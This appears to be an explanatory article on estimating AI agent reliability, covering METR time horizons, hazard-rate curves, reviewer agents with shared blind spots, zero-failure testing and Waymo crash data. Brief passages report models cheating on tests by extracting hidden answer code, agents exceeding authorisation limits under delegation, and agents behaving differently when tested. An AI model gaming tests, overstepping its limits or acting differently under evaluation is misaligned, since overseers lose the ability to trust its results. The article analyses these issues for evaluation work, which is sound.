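Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of human length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

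The 80% horizon is therefore h / 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1 and a tenth if β = 0.6.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures that METR's data file listed in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 0.17 |
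| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 0.18 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later fit to models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days.

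METR also has too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the one for Mythos Preview. A handful of tasks can change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7.

Cheating is an even bigger problem. In June 2026, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three different 50% horizons because the model had often exploited bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. An airline would face the same choice if its agent closed refund cases by marking them as paid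 without issuing the refunds.

METR's next update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

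Horizons on ordinary work may be far shorter than those on METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks. Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimated the horizons from the models' scores on another index.

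### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate reaches 80% only at lengths where few tasks are impossible for the agent, and even some quite short tasks are impossible for a given agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, so choosing shorter tasks within that range barely raises the success rate.

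The logistic curve exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. It predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. Correcting for them might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers both figures very uncertain.

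### A constant chance of failing

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is a constant hazard rate λ, with human time in place of clock time, so the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). Success halves with each further T = ln 2 / λ of task length:

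R(t) = (1/2)^(t/T).

T is the agent's half-life, and it is the same thing as its 50% horizon. Setting R(t) = p gives

t_p = T × ln p / ln(1/2).

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task and its 50% horizon is T, its 80% horizon is about 0.32 T, its 90% horizon 0.15 T, its 99% horizon T/69 and its 99.9% horizon T/693. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

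Ord expected this because a long task is a sequence of subtasks that must all succeed. The exponential curve follows if the agent's chance of getting through an hour's work is the same however the hour is divided into subtasks.

If a refund takes a clerk ten minutes, the airline would need an agent with a 50% horizon of 11.5 hours to get 99% success, and one with a 50% horizon of 115 hours to get 99.9%. At METR's faster doubling time of 129 days, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon about 3.3 years after.

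Ord found that the exponential fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, while the exponential predicts 0.32. The exponential fits the newer models in the table above less well. For four of the six, an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon would still lie within METR's confidence interval. But all six ratios are below 0.32, which suggests that agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

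Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted new fits to METR's data that used the Weibull curve,

R(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the direction of the hazard. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

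The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one at high reliability. The next table extrapolates from Opus 4.6. The Weibull and METR's curve both pass through its 50% and 80% horizons, while the exponential can match only the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 70 min | 70 min |
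| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 18 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 19 s | 7 s |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 0.4 s | 0.06 s |

No task takes a person 0.06 seconds, so the bottom rows show only how little the data constrain the curves there. In the fits that Ord discussed, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Neither curve fitted clearly better, and he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. An airline that needs its agent to handle refunds with 99% reliability therefore has to test it on refunds instead of relying on a horizon estimate.

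### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

If the hazard fell during a task, an agent that got through the first hours without failing would be increasingly likely to finish. The hazard might fall because agents notice their mistakes and recover. In 2025, Ord raised the same possibility for people, who succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at less than 1% of the 12-hour tasks.

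But the same pattern appears when no hazard falls. Suppose half of the airline's jobs have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of 16 hours, each with a constant hazard. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour jobs, 45% of four-hour jobs and 36% of eight-hour jobs. A single constant hazard calculated from the one-hour figure would predict 28% at four hours and 8% at eight. The curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long jobs come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it undermines the later conclusion. A fitted Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

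An agent's ability to recover from mistakes does not necessarily make its hazard rate fall over the course of a task. If an agent corrects half of its mistakes throughout a task, its hazard rate halves and its time horizon doubles, but its chance of success still falls exponentially with task length. The hazard rate falls during the task only if the agent makes fewer mistakes, or corrects a larger share of them, as it goes along.

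Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If a task has constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs of length t both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ(2t)). Two runs of a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. This also holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than a single two-hour run, the hazard is rising.

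METR's data lean toward a rising hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) of pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed. The task length at which pass^4 is 50% was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's main analysis of the newer METR data, the estimates for nine of the ten leading models pointed to a rising hazard, but none of the ten did so clearly when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed. No analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard.

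Even this test assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao checked the equivalent assumption on a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step had to multiply by a coefficient from one list and add a coefficient from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

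The longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused most of the added errors on the first model and about half on the second. So a long task can be harder from the start, in which case multiplying success rates measured on short tasks will overstate the chance of finishing it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set steps 25–48 as a fresh task, the error rate dropped back to about the level of the short version. These are toy tasks, but the results suggest that the airline should split a group rebooking into short jobs and check the booking record between them. The check is essential because a fresh start from a wrong value carries the error forward.

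### Parts in series and in parallel

A chain of subtasks is what engineers call a series system, one that works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

If a task has twenty independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time. Some AI results closely follow this rule of multiplying success rates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several mathematical skills. Models' success rates on these problems were roughly the product of their success rates on the separate skills, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on each of two skills would solve about 64% of the problems that combine them.

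A parallel system works if at least one part works. With independent failures,

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ).

Adding a second part can make a system more reliable if it checks the first part's work. Suppose an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, and a second agent reviews each refund before the money goes out and misses 5% of the errors. Then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of refunds go out wrong, which is 25 in 10,000 instead of 500. The two agents are each 95% reliable, but together they are 99.75% reliable.

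The reviewer is in parallel with the other agent for catching errors, but in series for getting a correct refund to the passenger, because both agents have to approve it. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct refunds, it sends 475 good cases in 10,000 to a clerk, along with the 475 bad ones it catches. Adding reviewers lets fewer wrong refunds through but sends more correct ones to a clerk.

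### When failures are shared

The product rule for parallel systems needs independent failures, and two language models reading the same ticket may not provide them. The correct formula is

P(wrong refund goes out) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses | agent errs).

The reviewer's miss rate has to be measured on the agent's actual errors. If the reviewer misses 40% of them because it misreads fare rules in the same way as the agent, 2% of refunds go out wrong, eight times the rate calculated by assuming that the two fail independently. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

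More reviewers of the same kind barely help. Suppose 37% of the agent's errors come from misreadings that every copy of the model shares, so no copy catches them, and each reviewer independently misses 5% of the rest. This gives the 40% miss rate for a single reviewer.

| Reviewers | Wrong refunds per 10,000, independent | Wrong refunds per 10,000, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
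| 1 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 185 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 184 |

A check on the payment ledger, or a clerk who knows the fare rules, would catch more errors than the second and third reviewers combined. The same arithmetic limits how much an airline gains from separating duties so that one agent proposes a payment and another releases it.

Repeated runs by a single model give some idea of how large the overlap can be. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were either all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and task length alone determined the odds of success. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, two runs would both fail on 42% of tasks of around two hours, compared with 25% if the runs were independent. These figures describe repeated attempts rather than reviews,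 and a model may spot in another's work an error it would have made itself. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a second copy's errors will be independent of the first's.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so Pan and colleagues call it invalid to multiply component reliabilities for such systems. How much the failures overlap will vary with the models and the work. The airline can measure the overlap in its own system by slipping the agent's real past mistakes into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer misses. Invented mistakes would be a poor substitute because they may be the kind the reviewer catches easily.

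Xu and colleagues (2026), cited by Pan and colleagues, found that in some centralised hierarchies, agents exceeded their authorisation limits more often as delegation grew deeper, even where they completed more of their tasks. For example, a manager agent might ask a booking agent to sort out a passenger's trip but leave the return flight alone, and the booking agent might omit that limit when it passes the task to a payment agent. If each handoff preserved such a limit 98% of the time, it would survive five handoffs in about 90% of cases. If the deeper hierarchy also completed more requests, an airline that tracked only completions would see it as an improvement.

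Adding agents doesn't by itself add information. Pan and colleagues report that Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) showed that, without new signals from outside, a single decision-maker can outperform a chain of delegates with the same information, because handoffs distort what the agents downstream believe. A reviewer gets a new signal if it opens the booking record itself, but not if it reads only the first agent's summary.

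## How much evidence does a reliability claim need?

Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent fails on at most one refund request in 1,000. A clean run of 100 test requests would be weak evidence, because an agent that fails exactly once per 1,000 requests gets through 100 of them without a mistake 90% of the time. In general, if requests fail independently with probability p, the chance that n in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline can rule out a failure probability above p with confidence C once that chance is no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives the zero-failure test:

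n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, n is 2,995 for p = 0.001 and 29,956 for p = 0.0001. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is approximately 3/p. The airline handles 10,000 requests a month, so it receives 2,995 requests in nine days and 29,956 in three months. To support a claim of one failure in a million, it would need 25 years of requests without a failure.

"95% confidence" here means that an agent less reliable than claimed would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Many good agents would also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000.

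A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Failures observed | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 1,000 | What 2,995 tests would show instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,742 | at most 1 in 630 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | at most 1 in 480 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | at most 1 in 280 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | at most 1 in 180 |

The airline has to choose its row before it starts testing. If it plans 2,995 tests but extends the test to 4,742 if it sees one failure, an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the airline repairs the agent after the failure, it must start counting again because the repaired agent is a new agent.

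### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Demonstrating the failure rates that aviation requires would take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A single copy on a test bench would run for an average of over a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

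Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined reliability growth models, which measure how the failure rate drops as testers find and fix bugs and extrapolate the trend to later versions. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Early bugs are easy to find because they cause failures often. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

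Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate as something that has a probability distribution. Suppose an assessor begins by considering every failure rate equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

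The assessor can therefore give only a 50% chance that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. After processing 10,000 refunds without a failure, for example, the airline could assume only a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures.

The best-known application of the zero-failure test is to self-driving cars. US road crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This figure is 3 divided by the human death rate. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer takes more than 10 billion miles, because the two rates being compared are nearly equal. Paddock said in GlobalSpec's coverage of the study that no developer had driven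 more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they released their cars.

By comparison, the airline can easily gather enough evidence for its claim of one failure in 1,000. But it would presumably want a much lower limit on how often the agent wipes its booking records. Showing that this happens at most once in 10 million requests would take 30 million requests without such a failure, or 250 years of traffic.

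### Using what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure test does not use anything the airline knows about the agent before testing. The airline may know, for example, that the payment system blocks any refund larger than the fare. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can include such knowledge, but it needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and nobody has a sound basis for choosing one. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on that choice.

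Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, start from a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. When testing produces no failures, this worst case has only two possible failure rates. One is ε, with the stated prior confidence θ, and the other is just above the claimed limit p. The number of tests needed is then approximately

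n ≈ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem, with ε set at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicles meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Suppose the airline's ε is one failure in 10,000. It would need about 830 tests without a failure if it starts out 90% confident, 3,270 if it is 50% confident and 5,710 if it is 10% confident.

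The test is shorter only because of the prior confidence, which needs evidence of its own. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the observation that expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than ε, however long the test goes on. In the RAND example, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula, compared with 435 million for the classical test. The increase is so large because the worst case now includes cars that are either nearly perfect or worse than human drivers, and a nearly perfect car would hardly ever have had that death, so the death is evidence that the car is worse.

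The assessor also needs records that distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car. Such a monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor may draw dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to treat the log cautiously. Similarly, an airline log with a single box for "wrong refund" would not separate overpayments from refusals of valid claims.

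Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, a more gradual approach by Bishop and colleagues. The operator starts with a small deployment and claims only that it will probably run safely for a limited period. If it does, the operator uses that record to justify a larger deployment. The airline could let its agent handle 1,000 refunds before allowing it 2,000, to limit the damage a bad agent could do.

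### Faster and harder tests

Testers can also gather evidence faster than ordinary use supplies it. Pan and colleagues follow Hong and colleagues in dividing accelerated testing into three kinds: more use, harder inputs and harsher environments.

The simplest way to get more evidence is to use the system more, since the airline can run thousands of saved requests through parallel copies of its agent in an evening. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for their one-in-a-billion target, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing at its normal speed. A system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. The refund agent receives a request about every four minutes, so testing it faster than requests normally arrive could save a good deal of time.

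However, somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check a refund, 2,995 tests take about 500 hours of work, and 29,956 take nearly 5,000. The time spent checking limits how many tests the airline can run, and faster computers don't reduce it.

Testing harder inputs makes better use of the clerk's time. Suppose 1% of requests involve partly used tickets and the agent gets 5% of those wrong, which amounts to five failures in every 10,000 requests. A random sample of 2,995 requests would contain about 30 such tickets and would have a 22% chance of showing none of these failures. If the airline instead tests 300 partly used tickets, it should see about 15 failures. It can then multiply the 5% failure rate by the 1% share to get these tickets' contribution to the overall failure rate. The accuracy of that result depends on the airline's estimate of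 the share, which may be poor for unusual requests.

Harsher environments include broken tools, slow servers and corrupted memory. Pan and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who injected faults into the web traffic between agents and their services and found that reliability depended on the software around the model as well as on the model. Such results are hard to convert into a failure rate for normal conditions. An engineer who tests a component at high temperature can often use a physical law to estimate its life at room temperature, but no comparable law exists for an agent whose payment tool times out on every fifth call. These tests are good for finding faults and checking that the system recovers, but they can't replace a count of failures under normal conditions.

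### Waymo's 271 million miles

Running a very large fleet is the most direct way to accumulate the mileage Kalra and Paddock call for. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In a June post, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover the 275 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

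| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can't explain that difference, because with three crashes observed, the upper end of the 95% interval for the expected number is 8.8, which is still 85% below the human benchmark.

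Deaths are much rarer, so we can learn far less about them from the same mileage. At the national human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference. Splitting the data by city causes the same problem. In the June post, Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have averaged 1.2 over the same distance. At that average, a typical driver would have had none about 30% of the time.

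The human baseline is open to several criticisms, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver. No public data provide a good baseline for taxi drivers. The human baseline accounts for where Waymo drives but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also excludes freeways, so the results cover only surface streets.

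Crash reporting differs too, because Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas people often don't report crashes to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a police report. For its injury benchmark, Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities. If the true figure were zero, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployment, which if anything favours the human drivers.

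These criticisms cast doubt on how large Waymo's advantage is more than on whether it exists. A careful human driver would need a crash rate about one-twentieth of the average to match Waymo on serious injuries. Newer cars do not explain the gap either. Waymo reports that a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models.

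Fleets can therefore accumulate the mileage that seemed out of reach in 2016. But Waymo did so by carrying passengers, after deciding on other grounds that its cars were safe enough to release, so Kalra and Paddock's point about proving safety before release still stands. The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because smaller groups would give less precise results. The figures are thus a good estimate of what the service has done so far, but weaker evidence about a version released last week.

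### Where the formula fails for AI

The zero-failure test applies when the trials are independent and sampled from the conditions of actual use, the system does not change, and every failure is detected. Any of these assumptions may not hold for AI systems.

Tests often resemble each other. If the airline runs 600 different requests five times each, it has 3,000 runs but much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests would provide. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

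n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 1,000. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given request, they are worth only 600, and a clean result shows at most one failure in 200.

Failures can also come in streaks. In the model used in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed. Suppose that after one wrong refund the next is wrong half the time, perhaps because both use the same outdated fare table. For the same overall failure rate, failures then come in fewer, larger clusters, so a series of tests is more likely to contain no failures. The airline would therefore need about 6,000 tests with no failures to support its claim.

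If a language model judges the refunds and misses 30% of the wrong ones, the airline needs about 4,280 clean tests instead of 2,995. False alarms are at least as troublesome, because a judge that rejects one correct refund in 200 would report about 15 failures in 2,995 tests of a perfect agent. A judge's errors also may not be independent. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models judges that grade answers in batches, with each verdict depending on the ones before it. The fitted models predicted the judges' behaviour well on 100 new batches, with 34 of the 36 quantities checked falling within their 95% prediction intervals. Shuffling the answers and averaging over several orders reduces the influence of any one order, but it won't correct a judge that misreads the fare rules every time.

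Test tasks can differ from real use. Suppose the airline's tests contain no group bookings, which make up 3% of its traffic, and the agent gets 5% of them wrong. Group bookings alone then cause 15 failures in 10,000 requests, which is more than the airline's limit, and no number of successful tests on single passengers would reveal these failures. Hong and colleagues point out that a system's training data also limit the conditions it can handle, so an input can be outside the operating envelope even if it looks ordinary to its users.

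An agent may also behave differently when tested. If it can tell test requests from real ones, a test run without failures gives an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests. Pan and colleagues warn of a related problem in self-improving systems, which may score higher by exploiting the evaluator. More tests of the same kind would not help in either case. The airline could instead mix test requests into real traffic, or have clerks check a random sample of completed refunds.

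*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if it was done on the same version of the software. Under this rule, frequent updates limit how much evidence the airline can gather from use. If it updates the agent every month, each version handles 10,000 requests, and even a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is at most about one in 3,300. To claim a rate of at most one in 10,000, the airline has to update less often, run more tests before each release or justify carrying over evidence from the previous version.

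Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries evidence over from an old version to a new one by assuming the new version is an improvement. This is a big assumption for a language model, since an update that fixes how it handles one kind of refund can break how it handles another. Regulators have their own rules for handling changes. Ferrario and Hatherley note that under the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical AI, developers specify expected changes in advance, along with the methods for controlling them. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but many smaller changes that affect a system's outputs do not.

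### What a benchmark score is an estimate of

The problem of similar tests also arises with benchmarks. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The airline would usually care about generalized accuracy, because its passengers won't repeat the test questions.

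Suppose the airline runs its agent five times on each of 200 test requests, and 90% of the 1,000 runs succeed. A naive interval treats all 1,000 runs as independent. A better one separates the variance between requests, σ²_B, from the variance between runs of the same request, σ²_W. With n requests and K runs of each,

variance of benchmark accuracy = σ²_W / (nK)

variance of generalized accuracy = σ²_B / n + σ²_W / (nK).

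If σ²_B = 0.06 and σ²_W = 0.03, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Naive, 1,000 independent runs | 88.1%–91.9% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 88.9%–91.1% |
| Generalized accuracy | 86.4%–93.6% |

The naive interval is too wide for these 200 requests and too narrow for the requests that passengers will make. An airline that requires at least 88% success would approve the agent on the naive interval, although the correct interval for future requests extends well below 88%. Running each request 50 times instead of five would barely narrow the correct interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 requests.

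Keller and colleagues go further with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form,

ln[ P / (1 − P) ] = a + b,

where P is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, a is the ability of the AI model and b is a random effect for the question's difficulty. Each question keeps the same b across repeated runs, so the calculation doesn't mistake five runs for five new questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the same device for repeated prompts.

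NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, and the central estimates were similar across methods. Its precision depends on additional assumptions, including assumptions about how difficulty varies among questions. If the airline's hard requests form a separate cluster, such as group bookings in a storm, a bell curve may describe the spread of difficulty poorly.

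The model also helps show why an agent fails. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about formal logic, they were less consistent on each question, but their average scores varied less from question to question. The difference between the two sets resembles the difference between the patchy agent and the erratic one.

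### Failure counts from the field

Field data avoid many of the difficulties of artificial tests, but calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much the system was used as well as how many incidents occurred. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection that records agents' failures together with the amount of use and the software version.

California's disengagement reports do come with mileage, so Pan and colleagues could also use the 479 events from 2017 to 2019 to ask whether each company's cars were improving. This is a recurrent-event analysis, since the same fleet can fail many times. For company m in month t, they modelled the number of disengagements as

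N_mt ~ Poisson( exp(α_m + β_m t) × x_mt ),

where x_mt is the number of miles driven. The coefficient α_m sets the company's starting rate, and e^β is the factor by which its rate changes each month. A value of e^β below 1 means that disengagements per mile are falling, which is reliability growth.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. Real failures often vary more than that, because they cluster in bad months, and statisticians call this overdispersion. Pan and colleagues measured it with

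φ = [ Σ (y − μ̂)² / μ̂ ] / degrees of freedom,

where y is the observed count and μ̂ the count that the model predicts. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be close to 1. When it is larger, the quasi-Poisson method multiplies the standard errors by √φ. In the table below, the intervals follow from the estimates and widened errors that Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
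|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

For Waymo, the ordinary Poisson standard error of β is 0.011, and the estimate of −0.021 looks like a weak improvement. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, which makes the estimate easily compatible with no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. The change is modest, since even the uncorrected interval just about reaches zero. Pony AI's data are the most overdispersed, but its improvement is large enough to remain evident after the correction. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to mean much.

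The airline could make the same mistake with its monthly totals. Suppose failures rise from 10 in one month to 24 in the next, with equal traffic. Under the Poisson assumption, the increase of 14 is 2.4 times its standard error, so it looks like a real deterioration. But if storms and supplier faults tend to spoil many refunds at once, so that φ = 3, the increase is only 1.4 times its standard error.

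The correction widens the error but doesn't explain the extra variation. Changes in routes or the mix of vehicles might be responsible, and monthly totals hide differences among individual cars. Pan and colleagues point to a more detailed analysis by Min and colleagues (2022), who followed each vehicle separately, compared four forms of growth curve and found improvement at some of the companies. Zhao and colleagues were more cautious with Waymo's disengagements over 51 months. They checked each growth model's past forecasts against what happened next and used the errors to adjust later forecasts, rather than trusting any single model in advance.

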